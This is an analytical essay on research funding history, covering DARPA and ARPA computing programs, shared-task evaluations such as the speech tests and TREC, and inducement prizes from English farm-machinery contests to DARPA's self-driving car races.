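ARPA opened a computing office in 1962 under J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted people to work with computers directly instead of handing in punched cards and waiting for the result. Licklider and his successors gave large sums to a few universities, including MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Tech (now Carnegie Mellon) and later Utah. The money paid for machines, staff and students, and at some universities it supported most of the computing research.

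The agency's director, Jack Ruina, gave office heads unusual freedom. According to Fuchs, he encouraged them to use money that did not expire at the end of the year, commit funds several years ahead, accept unsolicited proposals and choose contractors without competition. Little of this was targeted solicitation in the strict sense. Licklider chose the people and let them decide most of the details.

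Robert Taylor, who ran the office in the late 1960s, organized meetings for the graduate students on its projects, separate from those for their professors. Many of these students later took the subject to new places. John Warnock and Edwin Catmull, who both studied at Utah, co-founded Adobe and Pixar respectively. Taylor joined Xerox's new research center in Palo Alto in 1970 and hired several people ARPA had funded. By then a growing industry could employ these researchers, and new university computer science departments needed professors.

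Computer science passes all four tests of a lasting field, but DARPA was one of its main funders for decades, much longer than a normal program lasts. When Tether moved money away from universities after 2001, computer scientists protested loudly and lost a good deal of funding, but by then the field also had support from industry, NSF and thousands of undergraduates.

### Strategic Computing

In 1983, DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year plan to produce machine intelligence for the military. Its planners arranged the work in layers. The bottom layer was faster chips and parallel computers, which split a problem among many processors. The next was software for vision, speech and expert reasoning. The top layer was a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. DARPA expected each layer to supply the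 one above it on schedule.

By 1993, DARPA's Strategic Computing program had spent about $1 billion without producing machine intelligence. Roland and Shiman, in their history *Strategic Computing* (2002), attribute much of the failure to the difficulty of connecting the program's layers of technology. Its autonomous vehicle drove itself along roads at a test site in Colorado, but the Army had no immediate use for it, and DARPA ended the project. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, doubted the promises made for expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from specialists) and cut much of the money for AI.

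What remained after a program ended depended on who else wanted the work. Parallel computing had customers in government laboratories, and in 1991 Congress authorized a federal program for high-performance computing that continued much of the work. DARPA itself kept funding speech research, using regular scored tests. Robotics researchers at Carnegie Mellon kept building self-driving vehicles with other support, and the university later entered the Grand Challenges, DARPA's robot-vehicle races. Expert systems research had depended heavily on companies that sold the systems and the special computers they ran on, and much of it ended when that market collapsed in the late 1980s.

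The initiative therefore failed to meet its goals but left behind several research groups and technologies. It did not found a new field. Most of its university teams belonged to computer science or robotics before 1983 and still did after 1993.

### Explainable AI

The Explainable AI (XAI) program, which Gunning presented in 2016, had a much narrower aim. DARPA wanted people who use an AI system to understand it, trust it when they should, and manage it well. The program was planned in 2015, and its research ran for four years from 2017 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Some teams worked on systems that classify events in mixed data such as video and text, and others on systems that control a simulated vehicle or robot.

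DARPA's call for proposals, quoted in *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*, asked for the program to end with a library of software that military or commercial users could refine and adopt. This is a sensible way to pass on a technology, but it does little for researchers, because a software library does not fund doctoral students or create professorships. The program also lasted four years, which is shorter than many American doctorates, so a student who joined at the start might have needed other money to finish.

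The retrospective reviews what succeeded and what failed, but its authors were better placed to judge which methods worked than whether the program built a field. Two of them, Gunning and Matt Turek, were at DARPA, and the paper was written in the year the program ended, too early to know which researchers would stay in the field. Researchers in universities and AI companies still work on explaining AI systems, but much of the company research comes from a separate effort to understand the internal parts of neural networks.

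### What carried each program forward

| Program | Who paid afterward | University posts | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials laboratories, 1960–72 | NSF, then also states and universities | More materials departments, partly through renaming | 360 doctorates in the peak year |
| Computing office, from 1962 | Industry and NSF, alongside DARPA | New computer science departments | Many, some of whom founded companies |
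| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | A federal program for parallel computing, others for parts of the rest | Mostly in existing departments | Trained in existing fields |
| Explainable AI, 2017–21 | No designated successor; AI companies and general funders pay for related work | No new kind of department | Some, in a program shorter than many doctorates |

The two programs that did most to build fields let researchers choose much of their own work and supported a group of universities for about a decade or longer. They funded people and equipment more than results by a deadline. Strategic Computing also lasted a decade but tied its money to demonstrations. A funder could reasonably conclude that targets and reviews are good for producing a technology, but that steady support is better for building a field.

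The comparison has a serious weakness. Both field-building programs began in the early 1960s, when American universities were growing fast and hiring professors in almost every science. A student who finished a doctorate in materials in 1969 entered a very different job market from one who finished in 2021. Some of the difference that seems to come from DARPA's methods must therefore come from the period.

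The handovers also differed in how much planning they took. The managers Fuchs interviewed looked for a company or agency to take over as part of their job, whereas Congress forced the materials laboratories out of the defense budget, and NSF was the obvious place for them to go. NSF could take them because they already had buildings, equipment and staff, and a dozen scattered contracts would have been harder to hand over.

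### Were the topics ready to grow anyway?

Critics can object that DARPA's managers picked topics that were about to take off. This is almost certainly true in part, because managers spend a year finding out where researchers are already making progress. In the silicon-germanium case, all three researchers had begun their work before the manager called.

For the materials laboratories, the objection weakens the claim that ARPA thought of the field more than the claim that ARPA made it grow. According to the National Academies' *History of the Development of Interdisciplinary Materials Research Centers*, research leaders at General Electric and Bell Laboratories had urged the government to strengthen materials research at universities, and four universities proposed materials institutes in 1956. The government turned all four down, partly because officials doubted that it should pay for buildings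 on campuses. The topic was ready, but nobody would pay for what it needed until ARPA funded a dozen such laboratories, and it is hard to see who else would have done so at the time.

Universities would have taught computer science without Licklider. Computers were spreading through business and government in the early 1960s, and Purdue set up a computer science department in 1962, the year ARPA's office opened. It is less certain that interactive computing would have developed without him. In an interview in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*, the interviewee recalls a computing pioneer, evidently Douglas Engelbart, who demonstrated video calls and shared document editing in 1968. The interviewee says others in the field thought he was a "lunatic," while DARPA supported him. This is a single admiring anecdote, but it describes DARPA supporting work before it was popular.

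Strategic Computing counts against the objection that DARPA's managers were simply good at spotting topics that would have grown without help. In 1983, expert systems looked at least as ready as anything DARPA had funded before. Companies were investing in them, and Japan had begun a national project on intelligent computers. DARPA backed them through the program, but they faded.

DARPA's effect is hardest to isolate in explainable AI. Neural networks became much better at recognizing images after 2012, and researchers soon published ways of showing which parts of a picture a network relied on. A widely used method for explaining the predictions of almost any classifier appeared in 2016, before DARPA's teams started work. That same year, the European Union adopted a data protection law that gave companies another reason to care about explanations. Papers on the topic would have multiplied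 even without DARPA, so counting them after 2021 would mostly measure the growth of machine learning.

A better test would be whether the psychologists on the program's teams still publish with computer scientists, and whether their students do too. The boom in machine learning gave computer scientists plenty of reason to study explanation, but it gave psychologists much less reason to join them, and DARPA included psychology in its call. If these collaborations have lasted, DARPA probably added something that the boom would not have.

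## Shared data and scored tests in speech, language and text retrieval

DARPA regularly tested speech research through shared-task evaluations, in which many teams work on the same data and one organizer scores them all by the same measure. Speech recognition, language processing and text search each organized much of their work around such tests for years, which makes them the closest precedent for a field of AI agent evaluation.

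### How a shared-task evaluation works

1. *Common data.* The organizer defines a task, such as transcribing speech, and gives every team the same examples with the correct answers.
2. *A hidden test set.* The organizer holds back other examples until shortly before the deadline. Teams then run their systems on them without seeing the answers.
3. *One metric.* Everyone knows in advance how the organizer will turn a system's output into a score.
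4. *A neutral scorer.* An organization with no stake in who wins compares the outputs with the answers.
5. *A workshop.* Every team explains what it built and why it did well or badly.

The Message Understanding Conferences, which a US Navy laboratory ran from the late 1980s with DARPA's support, followed this pattern for software that pulls facts out of text. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) describes the procedure. Teams received sample messages and instructions on what to extract. Shortly before the meeting they received new messages, which they had to process without changing their systems, and the organizers checked the results against an answer key prepared by hand. In 1991, the messages were news reports about terrorism in Latin America, and a system had to fill in a form with the type of incident, date,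 place, perpetrator and target.

Speech evaluations usually score transcripts by word error rate. Suppose a caller says "show me the first flight from Boston to Denver tomorrow," which is ten words, and the system writes "show me the first flight from Austin to Denver." It has substituted one word (*S*), deleted one (*D*) and inserted none (*I*), so with *N* words in the correct transcript the score is

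$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}=\frac{1+1+0}{10}=20\%$$

Lower scores are better, and a very bad transcript can score above 100% because inserted words count as errors. The metric treats all words alike, so a system that dropped "me" and "the" would also score 20%, but the caller would still get the right flight. DARPA's evaluations of a spoken flight-information service in the early 1990s therefore also scored the answer that each system retrieved.

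The modern benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, descends from these evaluations. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists its parts as a prediction problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric and a public leaderboard. A benchmark usually has no deadline and often has no workshop or hidden test, so a team can try its system on the evaluation set as often as it likes.

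### Two attempts at speech recognition

In 1969, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories published a skeptical letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?" Two years later, when almost nobody had built a system for connected speech, a study group under Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon proposed that DARPA, then called ARPA, aim for one within five years. The system should accept connected speech from many speakers, using a 1,000-word vocabulary and a restricted grammar. It should misinterpret less than 10% of its input and need no more than about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech.

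The resulting program, Speech Understanding Research, ran from 1971 to 1976. According to KubeDojo's *Chapter 32*, an online history, ARPA gave contracts to Carnegie Mellon and two companies, BBN and the System Development Corporation. The contractors demonstrated four systems in September 1976, and Harpy, one of Carnegie Mellon's, met the specifications.

People in the field disagreed about how much Harpy's result meant. Harpy had hit a demanding target that the study group had set in advance. But it accepted only sentences that fit its grammar, which allowed an average of about 33 possible words at each point, compared with nearly 200 for BBN's system. BBN's system understood fewer than half of its test sentences. Each contractor had designed its own task, so nobody could tell how much of the gap came from better recognition rather than an easier grammar. DARPA did not fund a follow-on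 program.

Some researchers may also have relabeled existing work to fit the program. In Stanford University's *A Proposal for Speech Understanding Research* (1973), researchers already working on speech recognition proposed to continue "with broadened aims in the field of speech understanding" and to tie their work more closely to ARPA's program. The wording alone can't show whether the work changed.

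DARPA returned to speech research in the mid-1980s with a different method, in which every group would work on the same task and report the same metric. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces this method to Charles Wayne at DARPA and Fred Jelinek, who led speech research at IBM. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, did the scoring. An early task, spoken questions about naval ships, had a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, the same size as in 1971.

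| | Speech Understanding Research, 1971–76 | Scored evaluations, from the late 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A fixed set of specifications to meet by 1976 | A lower error rate than last time |
| Task | Each contractor designed its own | The same for every team |
| Scoring | A demonstration at the end | Regular tests that NIST scored |
| When a system succeeded | The program ended | Organizers moved to a harder task |

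The tests moved from naval questions to flight information, newspaper articles read aloud, news broadcasts and telephone conversations. In 2024, NIST was still running an evaluation of speaker recognition, the task of telling whose voice is on a recording.

A sponsor who sets a single target has to decide whether the contractors met it, and a dispute over that decision can prevent the next program. Regular scores avoid the dispute, since a team that misses this year's best result still has a score to improve on. They also speed up the research. *More than Marketing?* (2024) cites the computational linguist Kenneth Church's point that frequent scoring let researchers improve systems in small steps instead of waiting for an occasional evaluation. It also notes that well-defined goals and tasks made the field easier to enter.

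However, the later program had advantages unrelated to scoring. By 1987, computers were far faster, and IBM and Carnegie Mellon had spent more than a decade developing statistical methods that the 1971 study group could hardly have planned for. Speech Understanding Research had paid for some of that work, including Harpy. Some of the progress credited to the evaluations would have happened under any sensible funding arrangement.

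### Where the speech researchers went

Between 1989 and 1994, DARPA used these tests and related workshops to bring speech researchers together with people who worked on written language. *Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky, 2012) traced what happened to both groups through the papers they published. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is the main professional society for language processing, and its online archive covers its own conferences and many related ones.

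The archive held about 13,000 papers from 1965 to 2008, by roughly 11,000 authors, and the analysis starts in 1980. Software grouped the words in the papers into 100 topics. Two senior researchers threw out 27 meaningless ones, such as lists of pronouns, and named the other 73. A paper counted toward any topic that made up at least a tenth of it, and its authors counted as working on that topic in the year it was published.

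For each year, Anderson and colleagues counted how many people worked on each pair of topics, then checked which years resembled one another. The years fell into four periods: 1980–88, 1989–94, 1995–2001 and 2002–08. The second period coincides with the government-sponsored tests, although the software had no information about them.

They measured retention between one three-year window and the next as the number of people who published in both windows divided by the number who published in either. If 100 people publish in each window and 50 of them publish in both, the score is 50/150, or a third. To exclude people who were only briefly in the field, they counted only authors with at least ten papers in the archive, though the trend looked similar without that rule.

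Retention rose sharply when the tests began and fell when they ended, but it stayed above its earlier level. It rose steadily from 2002, when companies were taking more interest in the field.

Anderson and colleagues checked whether people had come only for the tests by looking at the 50 most prolific authors who first appeared in the archive in 1989. Half were speech researchers. Of those 25, 16 never published in the ACL conferences again after the tests ended. The other nine, or 36%, stayed, mostly by shifting from speech toward written language. In their conclusion, they call this "a large percentage," which overstates it. The share among all the speech newcomers was probably lower still, because the sample included only authors with more than eight papers, and those who stayed had much longer to write them. They give no matching figure for the 25 newcomers from other subjects, so it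 is unclear whether 36% is low for the period.

Researchers could leave the ACL and keep working on speech. *Putting Natural in Natural Language Processing* (2023) notes that speech researchers mostly publish in their own venues. Speech made up 20% of the archive's papers in 1989 and about 10% in each of the next three years, largely because of one workshop that ran until 1992. DARPA strongly encouraged the people it funded to attend its speech and language workshops, so some of the 1989 influx were speech researchers publishing work they were already doing in proceedings that the archive happened to include. The 16 who left seem to have stopped attending a sponsor's meeting rather than given up speech research.

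The nine who stayed had changed what they studied, and researchers' moves between topics suggest that the tests affected language research more widely. Authors who had worked on the Message Understanding Conferences moved into evaluation methods and named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organizations in text. Once the tests ended, researchers largely stopped writing about the particular tasks but kept the statistical methods. A 1995 book review, *Review of Charniak's "Statistical Language Learning"*, reports that much of the foundational work in statistical language processing appeared in DARPA's workshop proceedings.

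Language processing drew visitors who later left, much as most grant holders in the European and NIH follow-up studies drifted back to their earlier research. Unlike those grant holders, the visitors left behind data, a way of testing ideas and a set of methods that established researchers in the field continued to use. Anderson and colleagues can't show that the tests caused this, because statistical methods were spreading through much of computer science and they had no similar field without tests for comparison.

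### The Text Retrieval Conference

Text retrieval, the science behind search engines, had researchers and an annual conference by 1978 but lacked realistic data. In 1975, Karen Spärck Jones of Cambridge and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed building a large shared test collection, but nobody funded it. In the late 1980s, the computer scientist Gerard Salton, who had spent more than two decades on automatic indexing, tried to persuade the search company DIALOG to use some of his methods. According to Rowe and colleagues, DIALOG declined because no one had shown that the methods worked on large collections.

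Around 1990, Charles Wayne asked Donna Harman, a NIST researcher, to build a document collection for a DARPA program on text processing. Her collection had about 750,000 documents, while the largest in common use had about 12,000. She suggested giving it to everyone and holding a workshop to compare results, and in 1992 NIST held the first Text Retrieval Conference, or TREC.

Retrieval systems need different metrics from speech recognizers. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the system retrieved. If a collection holds 20 relevant documents and a system returns ten, six of them relevant, its precision is 60% and its recall is 30%. Returning more documents usually raises recall and lowers precision.

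Calculating recall requires knowing every relevant document, and nobody can read 750,000 of them for each question. TREC solved this with pooling, an idea from Spärck Jones and van Rijsbergen. NIST combines the top results from each team, has people, many of them retired intelligence analysts, judge only those, and counts everything else as irrelevant. This could penalize systems that did not contribute to the pool. *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* (Soboroff and Awad, 2026) describes how Justin Zobel tested for this by rescoring each system in an early TREC collection without the relevant documents that only that system had found, as if its team had never taken part. Scores changed by 0.5% on average and by 3.5% at most. Researchers who missed the conference could therefore use the collection later and get a fair score, so each year's judgments remained useful.

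That advantage is shrinking because many TREC tasks now ask for written answers. Earlier judgments can be reused to score a new ranked list of documents, but not a new written answer. Soboroff and Awad call the current evaluation methods labor-intensive and a barrier to research.

TREC consists of tracks, each a separate task with its own data. The original general-purpose search track ended after 1999, even though 41 groups were still taking part. In its call for 2027, TREC (2026) requires every current track to apply again alongside new proposals, and the program committee says it will generally have to end one track to make room for another. A proposal needs a volunteer coordinator, enough interested researchers and a plan for judging the results that doesn't rely on NIST's resources. For 2026, TREC's *Call for Participation* lists seven tracks, three of them new.

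| Year | Groups taking part | Relevant change |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 22 | First conference |
| 1999 | 66 | Last year of the original search track |
| 2005 | 117 | Seven tracks, led by genomics with 41 groups |
| 2008 | 56 | Question answering and genomics had ended |
| 2011 | 121 | First year of a track on searching Twitter, with 58 groups |
| 2023 | 46 | Fewest since 1996 |
| 2025 | 73 | Groups from 23 countries |

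Participation depends heavily on which tasks are popular. The Twitter track, for example, lost more than a third of its groups in its second year. Some of the swings also occurred because NIST moved video search and question answering into separate conferences, which lowered TREC's numbers, and later brought them back, which raised them. The counts don't show whether the same groups returned. Still, after 34 years TREC drew more than three times as many groups as when it started, and almost none of its original tasks remained.

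Europe, Japan and India have copied the format and run their own series. Europe's CLEF grew out of a TREC track in 2000, Japan's NTCIR began in 1999 and India's FIRE began in 2008. All three were active in 2026. NTCIR's *The 19th NII Testbeds and Community for Information Access Research* announced a meeting in Tokyo in December, CLEF's *Call for Lab Proposals* invited new evaluations, and FIRE's *Call for Evaluation and Benchmarking Track Proposals* (2026) did the same for its 18th edition. Text retrieval thus meets the test of having more than one funder more clearly than NIH's implementation and genomics ethics programs do. But TREC is only partly responsible for the field, which had its own conference fourteen years before TREC began.

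### What TREC was worth

In 2008, NIST hired RTI International, a research contractor, to estimate TREC's economic benefits. The resulting study, by Rowe and colleagues, covers 1991 to 2009, when NIST and its partners spent about $29 million on TREC in 2009 dollars, or roughly $1.5 million a year. DARPA's average award to a single MIT project was larger than that. TREC was cheap because it paid for data, judges and a meeting, while the teams found their own money for research.

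Rowe and colleagues asked researchers how much TREC's resources were worth to them, a method economists call contingent valuation. They based their estimates on the 93 respondents, out of 404, who worked in the United States. Of those, 28 worked at companies that together accounted for 58% of US corporate research spending on retrieval, and 61 worked at universities.

The replies added up to $105 million in benefits, or $153 million after scaling up to include organizations that had not answered. At a 7% annual discount rate, each dollar spent on TREC returned $3.35 to $5.07. These figures count only benefits to researchers. Search engine users may have gained more, but the study kept that estimate separate.

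Nearly all of the 93 respondents were satisfied users of TREC, and 91 had used its test collections and 77 had attended a workshop. Someone who had tried TREC and found it useless, or whose approach to search it didn't suit, had little reason to fill in the survey. Respondents also had to put a price on something they had received almost free, which invites guesswork. I trust the finding that benefits exceeded costs more than the estimated ratio between them. Even if the benefits were less than a third of the lower estimate, they would still roughly cover the cost.

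The answers about students are more useful than the dollar figures for judging whether TREC helped build a lasting field. Two thirds of the academics thought TREC had led more people to pursue graduate degrees in the subject, and 84% thought that attending as a student improved job prospects. These are opinions from professors with a stake in the field, not enrollment figures. They do suggest that TREC gave newcomers a way into the field, since a doctoral student could take part without owning a large dataset or winning a grant.

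The economist Hal Varian of Google told Rowe and colleagues that TREC's influence on web search had weakened since the early 2000s because its collections had not kept up with those of the search companies. The respondents, by contrast, credited TREC with about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009. Varian was in a better position to know what Google used, but he was speaking for one company. The web's growth also makes TREC's effect hard to estimate, because companies would have invested heavily in search even without TREC. The number of sites rose from about 130 in 1992 to 600,000 in 1996.

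### Narrowing to the metric

A team that knows how it will be scored has a reason to work on whatever raises its score and neglect everything else. Researchers had noticed this by 1996, when *A General Architecture for Language Engineering (GATE)* described a bias in information extraction toward filling in templates, a task designed at the request of the US government. The same year, "Towards increasing speech recognition error rates," by Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan, argued that new approaches usually do worse at first, so a field that rejects anything with a higher error rate will stop finding them.

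*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) extends this argument to all of AI research. It distinguishes organic evaluation from formal evaluation. In organic evaluation, such as peer review and citation, many scientists weigh many qualities over years. In formal evaluation, a central body picks one or a few qualities and measures them quickly. Most sciences use formal evaluation for applied work, such as clinical trials, and organic evaluation for basic research. Using interviews, archives and publication data, Koch and Peterson argue that AI research switched to formal evaluation for its basic research too.

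In Koch and Peterson's account, AI before 1987 had generous funders, little oversight and rival camps that could not agree on what counted as progress. When funding collapsed, the US government turned the field toward scored tasks of military and commercial interest. Scores gave researchers clear goals and let newcomers join quickly. After 2012, deep learning, which trains large neural networks on a lot of data, proved very good at raising those scores. Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture," comparing it to a farm that grows a single crop. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), they partly blame the narrowness of benchmarks for the rapid decline of other methods, such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks, after about 2014. A later paper on the same history, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds that deep learning's opacity made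 organic evaluation harder, which made the field rely more on scores.

Koch and Peterson also give the most important reply, that AI's most dramatic progress came after the change and largely because of it. Their history stops in 2021, and scaled-up models have become much more capable since. The drawback they describe is that the field gave up other things, such as models that people can explain or that use less energy.

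Another reply is that scored tests can help unpopular ideas gain acceptance. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma until it produced striking results on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that people already trusted. He thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without such benchmarks. Statistical language processing similarly displaced older rule-based work during the years of DARPA's tests. These cases weaken the claim that scored tests are inherently conservative, but they do not rule out the worry of Bourlard and colleagues. Outsiders benefit from a test only after their method wins, and someone else has to fund the work until then.

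Researchers who lived through the change disagree about it. Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered "patient money" from DARPA, which came without required deliverables, and a small, trusting community. One blamed Tony Tether, the former DARPA director, for demanding metrics. Many others praised benchmarks, and one said that comparing results "really brought people together." These memories may be compatible, because patient money went to a few American institutions and the people who miss it are largely those who received it. Anyone with a computer could use a public test.

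It is also unclear how much of the narrowing the tests caused. Koch and Peterson say that deep learning benefited more than any other approach from large datasets and faster computers, and that technology companies spent heavily on both. Those companies would probably have pulled researchers toward deep learning even without scored tests. Speech recognition in the 1990s is a clearer case, because the complaint about error rates came long before that spending.

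Other critics doubt the scores themselves. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that machine learning should value ideas over rankings, cites evidence that the choice of test set can decide which method looks best, and that random variation between training runs can exceed the reported gains. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) objects that the people who build AI systems also decide how to evaluate them. This objection applies less to DARPA's speech tests and TREC, which NIST scored, than to benchmarks that AI companies design for their own products. NIST's scoring did not make the choice of tasks neutral, though, because the military's interests shaped many of DARPA's.

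TREC's rule that tracks must compete to continue is a partial remedy because it stops any one task from defining the field for long, but it does less to preserve a variety of methods. In 2025, seven of TREC's ten tracks involved systems that generate text or answers, or asked systems to choose among language models. Similarly, in the papers that Anderson and colleagues studied, language researchers dropped the government's tasks within a few years of the last test but kept using the statistical methods that had done well on them.

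## Challenges and inducement prizes

Teams that enter an inducement prize competition fund their own research, as they do in a shared-task evaluation, but the sponsor also promises a cash award for success. The winner may spend the award on more research but receives no further payment, and the losers have to find other funding or stop.

Sponsors now favor such contests much more than they used to. By 2007, inducement prizes made up 78% of the money in large prizes, according to a summary of a review for Rethink Priorities. The full review, *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), found little empirical evidence on whether such prizes work. Challenge Works (2026), which runs prizes itself, still describes the evidence on their causal effect as "emerging," partly because sponsors tailor each contest to its own problem.

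### What an entrant stands to gain

An entrant's expected gain, *G*, is

$$G=p\,(V+W)+B-C$$

where *p* is the chance of winning, *V* is the purse, *W* is whatever else winning brings (such as fame or contracts), *B* is the benefit of taking part regardless of the result, and *C* is the cost of competing.

A team that must spend $3 million for a one-in-ten chance at a $10 million prize has expected winnings of $1 million, so it expects to lose $2 million on cash alone. Entering makes sense only if other rewards make up the difference. These could be $2 million worth of experience, or a contract for the winner worth an extra $20 million. By contrast, a researcher with a one-in-ten chance of a $3 million grant risks only the time it takes to write the proposal.

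Entrants in the Ansari X Prize accepted worse odds than these. The prize offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a reusable crewed spacecraft to 100 kilometers twice within two weeks. The 26 teams together spent more than $100 million, according to *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011). With equal chances of winning, each team could expect about $385,000, less than a tenth of what the average team spent. Scaled Composites, which won in 2004, spent about $30 million, according to *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government* (Kay, 2011).

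If cash were the only reward and every team judged its chances correctly, total spending would not exceed the purse, because otherwise some teams would do better by staying out. The Ansari teams must therefore have wanted something besides the cash, overrated their chances, or both. Sponsors rely on teams spending more than the purse. Kay reports that some experts recommend a purse of only a quarter to a third of the expected cost of the research. The Ansari organizers deliberately kept their purse too small to interest the large aerospace companies.

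Teams have to fund the rest themselves, which limits who can compete. A start-up may have an investor, and Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen paid for Scaled Composites' spacecraft, but a university laboratory can't pay a doctoral student with a chance of winning. DARPA dealt with this in its 2007 contest for self-driving cars by giving 11 teams up to $1 million each in advance. This made the contest partly a grant program, and Kay reports that it helped some of the best performers, especially smaller teams, to stay in.

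Sponsors also spend more than the purse. The 2007 contest had a budget of $24 million, of which $3.5 million was prize money. Half of the budget went to the advance payments, and most of the rest went to running the event.

### A century of prizes for farm machinery

The best evidence on whether inducement prizes cause invention comes from English agriculture. The Royal Agricultural Society of England held machinery contests at its annual shows from 1839. Brunt and colleagues collected records of the contests through 1939, covering 15,032 competing inventions and 1,986 awards. The Society usually announced a year ahead which kinds of machine it would reward and what cash or medals it would give. Its engineers tested the entries, for example by timing plows over a measured area, and judges could withhold a prize if no entry was good enough.

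Brunt and colleagues sorted the inventions into 12 categories and tested whether each category drew more entrants in years when the Society offered more for it, after allowing for the category's own trend and for anything that affected all categories in a given year. Doubling the cash on offer raised the number of entrants by about 7%, and each extra medal raised it by about 12%. Offering more cash prizes attracted entrants, but offering larger ones did not. This suggests that entrants wanted to be able to say they had won, which helped them sell machines. The average cash prize was about a third of the price of a single winning machine.

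Brunt and colleagues measured invention itself by counting British patents in the same categories. The selection problem was serious, because the Society might have offered prizes for the types of machine that inventors were already improving. From 1856 to 1872, however, it rotated its prizes among three groups of machinery on a fixed three-year cycle, regardless of what inventors were doing. In those years, an extra medal was associated with about 8% more patents, and doubling the cash with less than 1% more. Among patents whose owners later paid £50 to keep them in force, a sign that they were valuable, an extra medal was associated with an 18% increase. Over the whole century, they found no significant effect on patents.

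The advantage of medals over cash is less certain than it appears from these numbers. The Society announced only 16 gold medals in the years covered, six of them for harvesting machinery, and it often offered cash alongside. Several of the medal estimates shrink or lose statistical significance after controlling for the cash. A medal's effect also depends on the reputation of whoever awards it. The Society was prestigious and its shows drew a median of 100,000 visitors, so a new funder's medal would probably have less effect.

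A prize can also move inventors from one subject to another without producing more invention. Of the 705 people who entered between 1856 and 1872, 454 entered again, and 95 of those changed category. Upcoming prizes did not make a change more likely. In the 2011 working paper, Brunt and colleagues concluded that redirected effort could not explain the increase in patents. In the published article, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), they made the weaker claim that it could explain only part of the increase. Inventors may also have patented work that they would otherwise have kept secret, or delayed patenting until the right year of the cycle.

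Patents also rose among agricultural inventors who never entered the contests. Brunt and colleagues think these inventors learned from the announcements which machines were worth improving. Mancuso and Broström found something similar in Sweden, where rejected applicants shifted toward a call's topic about as much as the winners did.

The machinery contests were more like a repeated call than a modern grand prize. An inventor who lost one year could examine larger rivals' machines at the show, read the judges' report and enter again in another year. Other British prizes of the period were less effective. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand awards by the Royal Society of Arts, found that inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually took out patents and ignored the prizes. The Royal Society of Arts at first refused to reward patented inventions, whereas the agricultural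 society accepted them. Galasso, Virag and Mitchell note in *A Theory of Grand Innovation Prizes* that most large prizes today also let winners hold patents.

### Who enters

The Progressive Automotive X Prize offered $10 million for clean cars that were realistic to manufacture and exceeded the equivalent of 100 miles per gallon. Fiona Murray of MIT and colleagues interviewed and surveyed the teams and watched the main events. According to MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012), 111 teams entered 136 vehicles. The teams mostly used their own money or that of friends and family, and three of them each spent more than they could have won.

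The teams included start-ups, families, racing enthusiasts and high schools. *Incentive competitions as a policy tool for technological innovation*, Campbell's thesis on the same contest, found that 35% of the teams had not existed before it. Of the teams that already existed, 17% had previously worked on something other than vehicles. NIH's targeted calls, by contrast, mostly drew scientists who already worked close to the topic.

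Many entrants told the researchers that they had come for publicity, new markets or fun, and that winning was not an important motive. Campbell found that teams who cared more about the money and the competition tended to do better, and that those who came for fun put in less effort. These are correlations within one contest, but they suggest that the newcomers who make a prize look popular do not always do most of the work.

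Kay's case studies support the same conclusion. Only three of the 26 Ansari teams carried out any kind of test flight, and only Scaled Composites tried to win. Most of the 12 teams in the Northrop Grumman Lunar Lander Challenge, a NASA contest for small rockets that could take off, hover and land, built and flew something. That contest ran every year from 2006 to 2009 and carried unclaimed money forward, so teams that failed could try again. Kay used documents, questionnaires and interviews to study three prizes widely regarded as successes, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often prizes succeed.

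Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012), in *Grand Innovation Prizes*, found that prize theory underrated how hard it is to specify the goal and overlooked the work of governing the contest. Kay advises sponsors never to change the rules after the announcement, but Murray considers such changes almost inevitable. The organizers of the automotive prize, for example, had to split their contest into two divisions and add two races.

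### Self-driving cars

An industry can survive without a lasting research field if customers keep buying its products or investors keep funding it. A contest can start either one without the other, and the two can compete for the same people.

DARPA held races for self-driving vehicles in 2004, 2005 and 2007. According to Kay, the races were meant to create a research community for the technology, which the military needed because Congress had ordered it to use more unmanned vehicles. In 2004, the best vehicle covered less than eight miles of a desert course of more than 140, and DARPA did not award the $1 million prize. The next year, 195 teams applied, including 35 universities and three high schools. Five vehicles finished a similar course, and Stanford won $2 million. In 2007, the vehicles had to drive among other traffic on a mock city course, and Carnegie Mellon won.

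Many of the competitors went on to found or lead the companies that now make such vehicles:

| Person | Part in the races | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Sebastian Thrun | Led Stanford's team | Started Google's self-driving car project in 2009 |
| Chris Urmson | Technical head of Carnegie Mellon's 2007 team | Joined Google's project, then co-founded Aurora, which develops driverless trucks |
| Dmitri Dolgov | Worked on Stanford's 2007 car | Joined Google's project and became co-chief executive of Waymo, the company that grew out of it |
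| Bryan Salesky | Worked on Carnegie Mellon's 2007 car | Joined Google's project, then co-founded Argo AI, which closed in 2022 |
| Jesse Levinson | Worked on Stanford's 2007 car | Co-founded Zoox, which Amazon bought in 2020 |
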